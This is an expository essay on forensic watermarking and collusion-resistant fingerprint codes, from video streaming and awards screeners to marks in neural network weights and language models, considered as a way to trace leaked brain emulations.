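Two minutes is enough only if the service numbers its viewers without gaps, the leaked clip covers the whole number and the examiner makes no mistakes. ETSI says that recovering the whole identifier takes a sequence of segments as long as the pattern. A service can handle clips that start anywhere by giving each viewer a random pattern that covers the entire film. The examiner then compares the clip's segments with each viewer's pattern, and each additional segment halves the number of innocent viewers who match by chance.

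| Length of clip | Six-second segments | Innocent viewers expected to match, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 | 31,250 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 977 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 30 | 0.001 |
| 4 minutes | 40 | 0.000001 |

A 30-second clip of a football goal therefore leaves tens of thousands of suspects, although several clips from the same account would narrow them down. The examiner also needs a longer clip to allow for misread segments. If the examiner reads each segment correctly 95% of the time, the chance of reading all 20 correctly is only 36%. With 40 segments, the examiner can tolerate a few errors and look for the viewer whose pattern is closest, because almost all of the roughly one trillion possible patterns are not assigned to any viewer.

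Adaptive bitrate complicates this further, because a streaming service stores every segment at several levels of quality and the player switches between them as the connection speed changes. Each level needs its own A and B, so a service with six levels has to store twelve files per segment instead of six. All the levels also have to follow the same numbering, or a viewer whose connection slowed down would receive the wrong bits. ETSI's solution is to send each segment's position in the pattern along with the video, from the encoder to the server that chooses the variant. DASH-IF (2024), the industry group that wrote the specification, proposed an updated interface that lets one marking program process several quality levels together.

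The watermark is also harder to read at the lower quality levels. A picture of 640 by 360 pixels has a ninth as many pixels as one of 1,920 by 1,080, which by the formula cuts the detection score to a third, and heavier compression adds further errors. To compensate, ETSI's format allows several consecutive segments to share a position in the pattern. If two segments carry each bit, the shortest clip needed to tell a million viewers apart grows from two minutes to four.

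A service can save space by marking less of the film. Giladi's *Integrating Forensic Watermarking into Adaptive Streaming Workflow* describes a workflow for the American cable company Comcast in which only some segments have two variants. ETSI's specification also allows an operator to turn on variant selection only for a big match and send everyone variant A for the rest of the day. Both methods reduce the number of clips that the service can trace.

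### Copies for awards voters

Before the Oscars and other awards, studios send films to voters, often while the films are still in cinemas. Pirates want these copies, called screeners, because the picture is far better than a camera recording made in a cinema. In the early 2000s studios began to put a different hidden number on each voter's copy. A duplication company made the copies, first on tape and later on disc, and recorded which number went to whom. When a film appeared online, the studio extracted the number and looked up the name. In 2004 investigators used such marks to trace leaked copies to a member of the Academy, which awards the Oscars.

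The Academy opened its own streaming platform for voters in 2019 and stopped using discs from the 2021 awards season. Such a platform can put a different mark in each member's stream, and discs can no longer get lost in the post. A 14-bit number is enough to give each of the roughly 10,000 voters a unique mark. Pirates usually want to release the whole film, so the examiner has two hours of material in which to find those bits. The number identifies a copy or an account rather than a person, since someone else in the house may have borrowed the disc or the password.

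Distributing screeners is the closest match to licensing an emulation to a few dozen laboratories. The provider knows every recipient by name, has time to prepare each copy before sending it, and can use far more computing power per copy than a streaming company could.

Tracing was already routine for expensive films a decade ago. *Forensic Watermarking for UHD Video* (2015), a set of slides from an industry conference, lists screeners, digital cinema, premium video on demand and hotel television among its uses. The slides also cite rules from MovieLabs, the studios' joint research laboratory, requiring forensic watermarks on premium content.

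### What the marks survive and why film is an easy case

DCI requires a mark in the picture to survive alterations such as recompression, cropping, resizing, added noise, changes of contrast and colour, swapped frames, and conversion to an analogue signal and back. A mark in the sound must survive echoes, overdubbing, speed changes of up to 10%, and length changes of up to 4% that keep the pitch the same. Both marks must be undetectable in close comparisons with the unmarked film. Picture marks must also survive the mixing of several copies, which requires specially designed payloads.

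These are demands on suppliers, and they don't show how often real marks meet them. Giladi states that an identifier in a stream remains after several rounds of camera recording, filtering and recompression. Kirovski and Malvar tested their system on a set of music recordings, and it still detected the mark reliably after a combination of alterations had made the sound worse than listeners would accept.

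A mark in a film generally only has to survive damage that leaves the copy watchable, because a pirate wants people to watch it. The studio can slightly change millions of pixels in each frame without viewers noticing. Changing a pixel doesn't affect the rest of the film, but in an emulation, a connection that is slightly too strong changes the input to one neuron, which may then fire earlier and alter the input to thousands of others.

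A film also doesn't change when people play it. Even twenty years later, a studio can subtract its reference copy from a leaked copy and be left with only the mark and the damage from copying. An emulation that learns would change its own connection strengths as it runs. Subtracting the reference copy would also leave the changes from everything it had learned since the provider handed it over, and those changes count as noise in the detection score.

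## Codes that identify licensees who combine their copies

A pirate with one copy of a film does not know where the mark is and has to damage the whole picture to remove it. Licensees who work together can remove the marks more easily because they can compare their copies, which differ only in their marks.

Suppose three laboratories hold copies of the same emulation, and each copy carries a six-bit payload. The provider hides each bit in its own group of connection strengths by adding or subtracting a pattern, as a film studio does with pixels.

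| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Laboratory B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laboratory C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaked copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Laboratories A and B subtract one file from the other and get zero everywhere except in the groups for positions 2 and 4. They take B's numbers at position 2 and A's at position 4, and leak a copy that reads 011010. Nobody received that payload. It matches each of the three laboratories' payloads in five positions out of six, so C, who is innocent, looks as suspicious as A and B.

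A and B's copies are identical at positions 1, 3, 5 and 6, so they could not tell that those connections carry a mark and could not change it. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, formalized this as the marking assumption, that colluders can change a payload only at positions where their copies differ. Whether the assumption holds depends on how well the provider has hidden the bits. It fails if colluders can erase marks they can't see, for example by adding noise to the whole file, so these codes need an underlying mark that survives such attacks.

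The same example shows why no such code can have a false accusation rate of exactly zero. A and C, or B and C, could also have made 011010, so whichever laboratory the provider accuses, the other two could have made the copy without it. This happens with any three binary payloads, because any two of the laboratories can build the payload that has the majority bit at each position. Where their bits agree, they already have the majority bit, and where they differ, they can choose either.

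Blayer and Tassa note in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* that identifying a colluder with certainty would require more possible values at each position than there are colluders. A provider could try this with connection strengths, using 32 slightly different values for 32 laboratories. But colluders can average their values to get one that nobody received.

A and B could also set the numbers at positions 2 and 4 halfway between the values in their two copies. This restores the unmarked original at those positions, leaving no bits there for the examiner to read. But positions 1, 3, 5 and 6 still read 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is consistent with A and B and rules out C. The colluders would hide better by choosing bits that make their copy look like other licensees' copies.

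### Boneh and Shaw's staircase

Boneh and Shaw's own code arranges the payloads like a staircase. For four laboratories it has three blocks, each containing many positions.

| | Block X | Block Y | Block Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Laboratory 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Laboratory 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| Laboratory 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

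The provider then shuffles the positions into a secret order, the same for every copy. Suppose laboratories 2 and 4 collude. Their copies agree throughout block X and differ throughout Y and Z. They can't tell a Y position from a Z position, because only laboratory 3's copy has different values in the two blocks. If they set a random half of the differing positions to 1, about half of Y and half of Z will be 1s.

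The examiner knows the order and finds no 1s in X, about 50% in Y and about 50% in Z. Only laboratory 2's bits change between X and Y, so the rise there incriminates it. The missing 1s in Z incriminate laboratory 4, the only one with 0s in that block. The proportion of 1s does not rise between Y and Z, as expected if laboratory 3 is innocent. The examiner of a pirate decoder reasons the same way from drops in its success rate.

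The blocks have to be long enough that chance can't produce a convincing rise. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, reports that Boneh and Shaw proved 2*c*² ln(2*c*/ε) positions per block are enough for *c* + 1 users and an error probability of ε. For 32 laboratories and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the code needs 31 blocks of about 34,500 positions, or 1.1 million in all. The code protects against any number of colluders, but its length grows with the cube of the number of users. Boneh and Shaw also had a version for many users and small coalitions, and its length grows with the fourth power of the coalition size.

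### Tardos's code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, cut the length of that version to roughly its square root by choosing every bit at random. The provider first decides on *c*, the largest coalition to guard against, and ε, the acceptable chance of accusing any particular innocent licensee. The payload then has

*m* = 100*c*²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

positions, where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

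For each position, the provider draws a secret probability *p*, called the bias. It picks an angle *r* at random between 0 and 90 degrees, excluding a small range at each end, and sets *p* = sin² *r*. This favours extreme values, so about a fifth of the biases fall below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. Each licensee's bit at that position is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. At a position with a bias of 0.1, about three laboratories out of 32 would get a 1.

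The examiner looks only at the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. At each of these, a licensee who also has a 1 gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and a licensee who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.

| Bias *p* | Licensee has a 1 | Licensee has a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3 |

A licensee gets far more points for sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy than for sharing a common one. The examiner adds up each licensee's points and accuses those, if any, whose total exceeds 20*c*⌈ln(1/ε)⌉.

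Suppose the provider wants to withstand ten colluders with a one-in-a-billion chance of falsely accusing any given person. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, which rounds up to 21. The payload therefore has 100 × 10² × 21 = 210,000 positions, and the threshold is 20 × 10 × 21 = 4,200 points.

### Why innocent scores stay low and a guilty one must rise

At a position with a bias of 0.1, an innocent licensee has a 1 with probability 0.1 and gains 3 points, or a 0 with probability 0.9 and loses a third of a point. The average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and it is zero at every other bias too. The colluders can't change this, because they never saw the innocent copy and so couldn't choose their bits to match it. The score at each counted position has a standard deviation of 1, so the total over at most 210,000 positions has a standard deviation of at most √210,000, or about 458. The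 threshold of 4,200 is therefore more than nine standard deviations above the average.

The colluders' scores depend on how often their copies agree. If every bias were 0.5, ten copies would all agree at only one position in 512, and the colluders could choose almost the whole payload. With Tardos's biases, ten copies agree at about a third of the positions. At roughly half of these, or 17% of the payload, all ten have a 1. Under the marking assumption, the leaked copy must also have a 1 there, so all ten colluders gain points.

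Where their copies differ, the colluders can choose the bit, which lets them decide who gets most of the points but hardly affects their combined score. If they choose a 1, the members who have a 1 gain points and those who have a 0 lose them. Tardos's biases make these gains and losses almost cancel on average, whatever the split. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) gives the exact sums in its proof. For ten colluders they come to about 0.32 points per position, or 68,000 points in all. If all ten stayed below the threshold of 4,200, their total would be less than 42,000, so at least one must be over it.

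In this example, Tardos's proof puts the chance that all ten escape below one in 10²². If more than ten people collude, they may all stay under the threshold and escape. The limit on false accusations still holds, because its proof works for a coalition of any size.

### Shorter payloads and the floor beneath them

Blayer and Tassa noticed that Tardos had chosen his constants for convenience, and that the 100 in his code-length formula could be reduced to 85. They also argued that a provider should worry much less about missing a pirate than about accusing an innocent person, because pirates tend to strike again. In their simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough. The assumption that pirates strike again suits film piracy better than emulation theft. A laboratory needs to leak an emulation only once, so the provider may get only one chance to catch it.

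Škorić and colleagues shortened the payload more by also scoring the positions where the leaked copy has a 0. All ten colluders have a 0 about as often as they all have a 1, so this doubles their combined score without worsening the bound on innocent scores, which allows a payload about a quarter as long. They proved a constant of 9.87 for large coalitions. Laarhoven and de Weger combined this scoring with Blayer and Tassa's tighter analysis.

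| Result | Constant in front of *c*² ln(1/ε) | Positions for *c* = 10, ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | 210,000 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | 178,500 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | 49,300 |
| The same, allowing a 50% chance of missing everyone | 10.89 | 22,600 |
| The same, for very large coalitions | 4.93 | does not apply |

No code can avoid the growth with *c*². Peikert and colleagues show why with a strategy colluders could use. Suppose any ten of eleven laboratories might have colluded. At each position, the ten count how many of their copies have a 1, then set the leaked copy's bit by tossing a biased coin that is more likely to give a 1 when the count is higher. Swapping one colluder for the eleventh laboratory changes the count by at most one, so the coin's bias changes only slightly. The number of tosses needed to tell two such similar coins apart grows with *c*², and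 each position supplies only one toss. If the payload is too short, any of the eleven possible coalitions could plausibly have produced the leaked copy. Each laboratory is absent from one of those coalitions, so the examiner can't safely accuse anyone.

Their proof applies when ε is extremely small, and Tardos proved a matching limit for more ordinary error rates. Huang and Moulin, in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), showed that the best attack for a large coalition is to copy each position from a randomly chosen member. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), the constant must be at least 2 for large coalitions, and no practical code at the time reached that limit. Better codes might therefore halve the length again, but not shorten it much further.

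### A few dozen laboratories

These lengths are a serious problem for films. A two-hour film with one bit in each six-second segment has room for 1,200 positions. By Laarhoven and de Weger's formula, a service with a million viewers that accepts a 50% chance of identifying none of the colluders needs about 900 positions to withstand two colluders and 22,600, or 38 hours of film, to withstand ten.

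A provider with 32 laboratories is better off, because coalitions are likely to be small. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing any innocent laboratory, the formula with the constant 23.79 gives a code of about 3,700 positions. A fly's 25.6 million connections would provide roughly 6,900 connections per position.

The examiner can also score groups of suspects together. Meerwald-Stadler mentions that this improves tracing but takes more computation. A million viewers form about 170 million billion possible groups of three, whereas 32 laboratories form only 4,960.

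Laarhoven and de Weger count someone who holds several differently marked copies as several users, so the size of a coalition depends on the number of copies rather than the number of institutions. A laboratory that received a newly marked file with every annual renewal would have a coalition of five after five years, without needing to trust anyone else. The provider can avoid this by reusing each laboratory's payload at every renewal.

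Even when nobody colludes, a mark has to carry a minimum amount of information. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, work out how much for AI-generated text, using a standard argument from information theory. If an examiner can recover *I* units of information about who received the copy, any method of naming one of *N* users fails with a probability of at least

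1 − (*I* + ln 2)/ln *N*

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For 32 laboratories, ln *N* is 3.47. If a mark yielded only one nat, the examiner would fail to name the right laboratory at least 51% of the time.

In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, with 4,096 users and samples 1,400 symbols long, the detector recognised 99% of marked samples but identified the right user for only 28%. Similarly, a provider might be able to prove that a leaked emulation came from one of its licensees without knowing which. Li and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that the information a mark can carry shrinks towards zero as the limit on changing the content gets stricter. A provider who wants to leave the emulated mind almost untouched can therefore put less information in the mark, and colluders reduce it further.

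### Averaging many copies

Because connection strengths are numbers, colluders can average all their copies instead of choosing one copy's value for each connection. They can then add a little noise everywhere, which also damages marks they can't see. *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* (Ergun, Kilian and Kumar, 1999) proved that, with enough copies, this attack defeats every possible mark, even if the colluders know nothing about how the provider made it.

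Suppose *t* laboratories average their copies and add noise, and the examiner correctly accuses one of them. Now replace that laboratory with an innocent outsider. The average moves by only 1/*t* of the difference between the two copies. If *t* is large enough, the noise hides so small a shift, and the new coalition could have produced almost the same file. The examiner would then accuse the same laboratory, which this time had nothing to do with it. For a mark spread over *N* numbers, the danger begins at about

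*t* = √(*N*/ln *N*)

copies, multiplied by a constant that depends on how much noise the colluders add.

The detection score for films helps explain this formula. Averaging *t* copies shrinks each colluder's pattern from strength *a* to *a*/*t*, so the score falls to *a*√*N*/(*t*σ). The table assumes the noise is as large as the original mark, so σ equals *a* and the score is √*N*/*t*.

| What the provider marks | Numbers marked, *N* | √(*N*/ln *N*) copies | Score if 32 laboratories average |
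|---|---|---|---|
| A few connections | 5,000 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Every connection in a fly | 25.6 million | 1,225 | 158 |
| Every connection in a human brain | 100 trillion | 1.8 million | 312,500 |

The human figure assumes 100 trillion connections, which would fill about a petabyte at ten bytes each. A provider with a few dozen licensees would never face 1,225 colluders, let alone 1.8 million. The first row is more worrying because a provider might mark only 5,000 connections to limit harm to the emulation. If twelve laboratories then averaged their copies, the score would fall below 6, the threshold used for films.

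Tracing can still work when colluders combine √(*N*/ln *N*) copies. Ergun and colleagues proved that the false accusation rate then can't fall below some power of 1/*N*, but that limit may be very small. In the fly example, 1,225 colluders would each score about 4.1, and an innocent laboratory would score that high by chance about once in 55,000 tests.

How the provider draws the pattern also matters. *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks* (1998) reports that a small, fixed number of copies is enough to defeat many marking schemes, but that a mark drawn from a bell curve survives until the coalition combines about √(*N*/ln *M*) copies, where *M* is the number in circulation. The proof assumes a particular statistical model of the content. Patterns that use only +*a* and −*a* are weaker because the original value lies halfway between two copies that differ. Twelve laboratories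 could recover the original at 2,047 out of every 2,048 connections. With the same noise as before, doing so would lower the score for a fully marked fly to about 2.5.

The averaging limit also assumes that the sum of the squared changes fairly measures damage. Ergun and colleagues concede that it often doesn't, and an emulation may well tolerate a large change in one connection but not in another. They also assume that colluders stop adding noise once it would noticeably degrade the copy. A thief who accepts a worse emulation can add more noise and so needs fewer accomplices. To bring the score for a fully marked fly down to 6, three laboratories would have to add noise about 280 times as large as the mark. If the mark changed each connection by 0.1%, the noise would typically change each one by 28%, and the thief would have to find out whether the emulation still behaved normally.

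## Marks in the weights of artificial neural networks

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an internal model the company had given to business partners for early access, and that an employee of one partner had leaked it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites this leak as an example of why developers want to trace their models.

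A provider of emulations could suffer the same kind of leak, and the stolen file would look similar. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength called a weight. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights, and the simulated fly has 25.6 million connections. Marking such weights is the closest working technology to marking an emulation's parameters.

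Developers can write a mark into a network's weights and read it from the file, or they can train the network to respond unusually to secret prompts, which an examiner can try on any running copy. Xu and colleagues call both kinds of mark fingerprints. They also review methods that recognise a network by its natural properties, but those methods can't distinguish between two licensees' identical copies.

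### Writing a mark into the weights

According to *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022), Uchida and colleagues made the first mark of this kind in 2017. They trained a network to do its task while also encoding a payload in its weights. For each bit of the payload, the developer draws a secret list of random numbers, one for each marked weight, multiplies each weight by its number and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. If a total has the wrong sign, training adjusts the weights until the sign is right. Thousands of weights together encode each bit, so none of them has to change much.

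*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermarking method that needs no training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and each score includes a constant called a bias. The provider adds a random number from a bell curve to each bias and keeps these numbers secret.

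An examiner with the model file subtracts the original biases and compares the differences with the secret list of numbers. An examiner who has only some text from the model adds up the secret numbers for each distinct token in it. The model uses tokens with raised biases more often, so marked text has a positive total and other text has a total near zero. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, examiners recognised at least 80% of marked passages about 300 tokens long when the secret numbers had a standard deviation of 0.5 or more.

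### What the removal proof covers

Christ and colleagues proved that to remove the mark, a thief has to change the biases far more than the provider did to add it. The factor is almost √*n* for a vocabulary of *n* tokens, which is roughly 60, ignoring constants, for the 50,000 or so tokens of the OPT models. The thief doesn't know the pattern, so nearly all of any change they make misses it.

The proof assumes a thief who has one marked copy and knows nothing else about the original biases. The thief's best guess for each original bias is therefore the marked value, with an uncertainty as large as the provider's noise. The proof also measures damage by how far the biases end up from the originals, rather than by how the model writes.

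The proof that the mark can be read from text also assumes that the thief changes only the last-layer biases and that the text is varied enough. Christ and colleagues argue that a thief who removed the mark by changing other weights could learn from the result how to remove it by changing the biases alone, but they leave the formal proof for later work.

The proof does not cover licensees who collude. If two of them hold copies with different noise, averaging the biases in those copies gives a better estimate of the original values than either copy alone. It also does not cover a thief who can estimate the original values from a published, related model, or who can train a comparable model without help. Christ and colleagues also cite a proof that a strong enough adversary can remove any mark from a language model.

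Their own attack added more noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B. When the noise was as large as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for marks with a standard deviation of at least 0.6. With a mark of strength 1 and noise twice as large, examiners still detected the mark in at least half of the passages, but another language model rated the text's quality at zero out of 100, compared with 60 for unmarked text.

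Fine-tuning, or further training, is a harder test for these marks. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared marks for openly released language models and found that all of them faded as Llama-2-7B was trained on more web text. One was a baseline labelled "Unremovable", apparently the scheme from Christ and colleagues. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested three other marks that are embedded in the weights and detectable in the model's text. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on public web text, the most durable mark was still detected in 60% of marked passages from one model and 66% from another, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The other two were detected in 37–39% and 17–19%. Both papers tested only whether a mark was present, not whether it could identify the licensee who received the model.

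### Secret prompts and trained responses

The second family of marks consists of secret prompts that each draw a set response from the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) embedded 24,576 of these prompt-response pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Earlier methods had embedded about 100.

The prompts and responses are hard to choose. If the prompt is gibberish, a thief can filter it out. If it is an ordinary sentence and the response is a random word, the model has to learn behaviour very unlike its usual behaviour, and this training damages the model. Nasery and colleagues therefore use ordinary sentences as prompts, with responses that are unusual but plausible.

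Suppose the prompt is "The old lighthouse stood at the edge of the", and the unmarked model gives "cliff" a probability of 50%, "sea" 20% and "village" 12%. (These numbers are invented.) Those three words together have a probability above 80%, so the provider skips them and picks one at random from the next three words on the list, say "world", "rocks" and "harbour". On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen response a probability of 1.4%.

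The provider then trains the model to give that response. To limit the damage, the provider moves the weights three-quarters of the way back to their original values after each training step, and uses ordinary text from the unmarked model for a quarter of the training material. The table shows the results for 1,024 marks. The benchmark score is an average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the last column is the share of marks that still worked after fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers.

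| Type of response | Precautions | Benchmark score | Marks that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but plausible | no | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but plausible | yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The precautions protect the model but weaken the marks. They keep the weights close to their old values, so many responses are only just strong enough to appear, and a little more training undoes them. The share of marks that survive also falls as the provider adds more marks. It was a little over 60% with 8,192 marks. The benchmark score did not drop significantly, even with 24,576 marks.

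A few lost marks don't matter if the examiner tries enough prompts. An unrelated model will give the chosen one of the three candidate words at most a third of the time. If the examiner tries *M* prompts and requires *m* matches, the false accusation rate is therefore at most

exp(−2(*m* − *M*/3)²/*M*)

With 100 prompts and 70 required matches, the chance of a false match is about two in a trillion. But each prompt may be usable in only one investigation, since presenting it as evidence reveals it, which is one reason to have thousands of prompts.

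Colluders can run their copies side by side and compare the answers. Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 licensees, three of whom did this. When their copies disagreed, the three gave the majority answer, gave the minority answer, or refused to answer, depending on the strategy. A fourth strategy was theoretically optimal.

The defence is to give each prompt to a random 24.3% of the copies, so that licensees share some of their marks. With 2,048 prompts, each copy has about 500, and any three copies have about 29 in common. The three colluders' copies agree on those 29, so the colluders see nothing suspicious and pass on the marked responses. An innocent licensee's copy has only about seven of the 29. The examiner accuses the licensee with the most matches, and with more than about 2,048 prompts this method almost always exposed one of the three colluders.

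Larger groups of colluders are much harder to catch. The number of prompts that guarantees success grows in proportion to 2ᴷ*K*ᴷ⁺¹ for *K* colluders, so going from three to five multiplies it by about 770. With a Tardos code, the same increase makes the payload less than three times as long. Nasery and colleagues think this hardly matters in practice, because running *K* models for every query takes *K* times as much compute. But colluders who average their weights into a single model avoid the extra compute.

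### Copies that carry a Tardos code

Two projects from 2026 tested whether leaks could be traced after colluders had merged their copies. Both concern federated learning, in which several organisations train one network without sharing their data. A central server sends every participant a copy, and any participant could leak theirs.

In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) read the mark from the running network. They made 250 secret images that look like random noise and trained the copies of 20 participants to sort them into different categories, using a Tardos code to determine which category each copy should assign to an image. The examiner scores the participants by a suspect network's answers.

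Tardos codes depend on the marking assumption, and merged networks break it. When two participants average their weights, the merged network often puts a secret image into a category that neither of their copies would have chosen. With ordinary training, a merged pair of copies still classified normal images well, but the examiner could no longer trace it. The server in *BlackCATT* therefore simulates collusion by averaging each copy with several others, one at a time, and adjusting the copy until the merged network gives one of the two assigned answers. It also alters the secret images so that small differences between copies change the answer.

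Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested 100 random coalitions of each size. On a task with 100 categories, they traced at least one member of every pair and every group of five. On a task with ten categories, they traced at least one member of every pair but nobody in 54% of the groups of five. When colluders also pruned the merged network (set its smallest weights to zero) and retrained it on their own data, tracing still usually worked for up to three colluders on the ten-category task and four on the 100-category task.

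A thief can also leak a copy from early in training. After 250 of 1,500 rounds, the network in the harder task was already 68.9% accurate, compared with 70.2% at the end. Tests using the final version of the secret images missed 72% of the pairs who merged such copies, while tests using the version from round 250 missed 8%. A provider that updates its secret images should therefore keep the old ones.

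Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues saw no false accusations when they limited the false accusation rate to one in a million, so they raised the limit to one in ten to have some to measure. The examiner then accused the wrong participant after at most 4.2% of simulated leaks, and accused somebody in 8.4% of tests on networks nobody had stolen. The researchers rejected a setting that earlier work had found better at catching colluders, because it sometimes led to false accusations against particular participants.

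In *ZK-Trace*, Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) studied a network that recognises interference with satellite navigation. Operators would send copies to monitoring stations, and a leaked copy would help jammers find signals that the network misses. The researchers simulated ten stations and repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Each station's copy carried a 512-bit Tardos payload, spread over 4,800 scale factors that regulate signals between layers.

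Across 16 trained systems, the examiner identified the source of all 160 single copies. It traced 712 of 720 pairs of averaged copies and never named an innocent station. The payload was designed for two colluders, and tracing was less successful with larger groups. In a separate set of tests, the examiner traced 95% of groups of three on the navigation task and 75% on the photographs. It traced 15% of groups of eight on the navigation task and none on the photographs.

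A second version hides 2,048 bits in the network's internal responses to fixed test inputs. The examiner used it to trace every group of up to five on the navigation task and every group of up to eight on the photographs. The first version lowered the accuracy of the stations' copies by about 4.5 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 4.8 to 6.1. The system can't distinguish a leak by a station from a leak by the server, which has held every copy.

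### Stronger attacks and guaranteed limits

Published robustness tests tend to overstate how well marks resist removal, because the people who invent a mark usually choose the attacks. Bansal and colleagues list four schemes from 2017 and 2018 whose inventors all reported that their marks resisted removal. Later researchers removed all four kinds of mark without making the networks less accurate, by combining and tuning familiar kinds of edit. Bansal and colleagues had trouble fully reproducing one set of these removals, so the results also depend on details of the network and the attack.

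Karim and colleagues tested many edits on a companion mark in the same scale factors. This mark identifies the stations that helped to train the shared network. The figures for the navigation task come first, followed by those for the photographs. Guessing would identify 10% of stations and give an accuracy of 20%.

| Edit | Stations identified | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% / 100% | 93% / 85% |
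| Pruning by half | 98% / 100% | 31% / 52% |
| Heavy noise | 98% / 100% | 27% / 26% |
| Rounding to four possible values | 98% / 100% | 29% / 29% |
| 100 rounds of fine-tuning | 98% / 100% | 82% / 79% |
| Training a new network to imitate the old one | 15% / 15% | 80% / 81% |

The crude edits ruined the network before they affected the mark. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one, erased every mark in the weights that Karim and colleagues tried, including those of rival schemes, without ruining the network. This is because the new network learns the task without inheriting the old scale factors. The mark in the internal responses survived in all 20 runs when the new network also copied those responses, but in none of 20 when it copied only the outputs. An insider who reversed the mark in the weights and randomly scrambled the one in the internal responses escaped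 in 5 of 20 runs. With more computation, the outcome ranged from all 20 copies escaping to all 20 showing signs of tampering.

Bansal and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold against any future attack. Their examiner makes many copies of the suspect network, adds fresh random noise to the weights of each one, and counts how many of the secret prompts each copy answers as trained. The examiner then takes the median count as the reading. If a thief moves the weights a shorter distance than the noise typically moves them in any one direction, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the median can't fall far.

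Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the thief changes the weights by at most ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The provider ranks the noisy copies of the original network from worst to best. The thief can't push the median below the score of the copy a fraction Φ(−ε/σ) of the way up this ranking, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. When ε and σ are both 1, that fraction is 16%. In one test on CIFAR-10, the copy at that position gave 51% of the trained answers, so no change within a distance of 1 could push the median below 51%. The guarantee was 93% at a distance of 0.8 and only 5% at 1.2.

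A distance of 1 is small: spread evenly over 11 million weights, it changes each by 0.0003. Gentle fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.9 in its first pass through the data, leaving the guaranteed zone in less than half a pass. Faster fine-tuning moved them by about 20. But Bansal and colleagues also found that a change of 1.8 in the worst possible direction reduced the network's accuracy to 8%, no better than guessing. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and a guarantee based on size alone can't extend much beyond 1.

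The marks often survived changes beyond those the proof covers. On CIFAR-10, noisy copies still gave all the trained answers after 50 passes of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the faster fine-tuning erased the mark, and a harsher form of imitation erased it on every dataset. Adding the mark lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86%.

### What carries over to an emulation

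The same arithmetic applies to an emulation, because its connection strengths are also numbers. A provider could mark them with added noise or weighted sums, and colluders could average them.

Distillation applies less well to brain emulations. A program that learned to imitate an emulation's outputs would be only a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. That might satisfy a thief who wants a convincing chatbot, but not one who wants to experiment on the mind itself.

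Developers limit the damage from a mark by training the network on the mark and its task together. Training then repairs much of the damage, and test scores show how much is left. This is the hardest part to transfer to an emulation, whose connection strengths come from measurements of a brain. There is no task to train an emulation on, and any retraining may overwrite the person's memories. Christ and colleagues' method avoids retraining, but they still judged the result by the average quality of short texts.

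Averages can also hide uneven damage. In *ZK-Trace*, the marked copies became 4.4 points worse at recognising a typical category of photograph and 10.9 points worse at a typical kind of interference, with larger losses on the harder kinds. A developer may accept such losses in a classifier. A person, however, could lose all memory of one friend and still pass almost any general test of memory.

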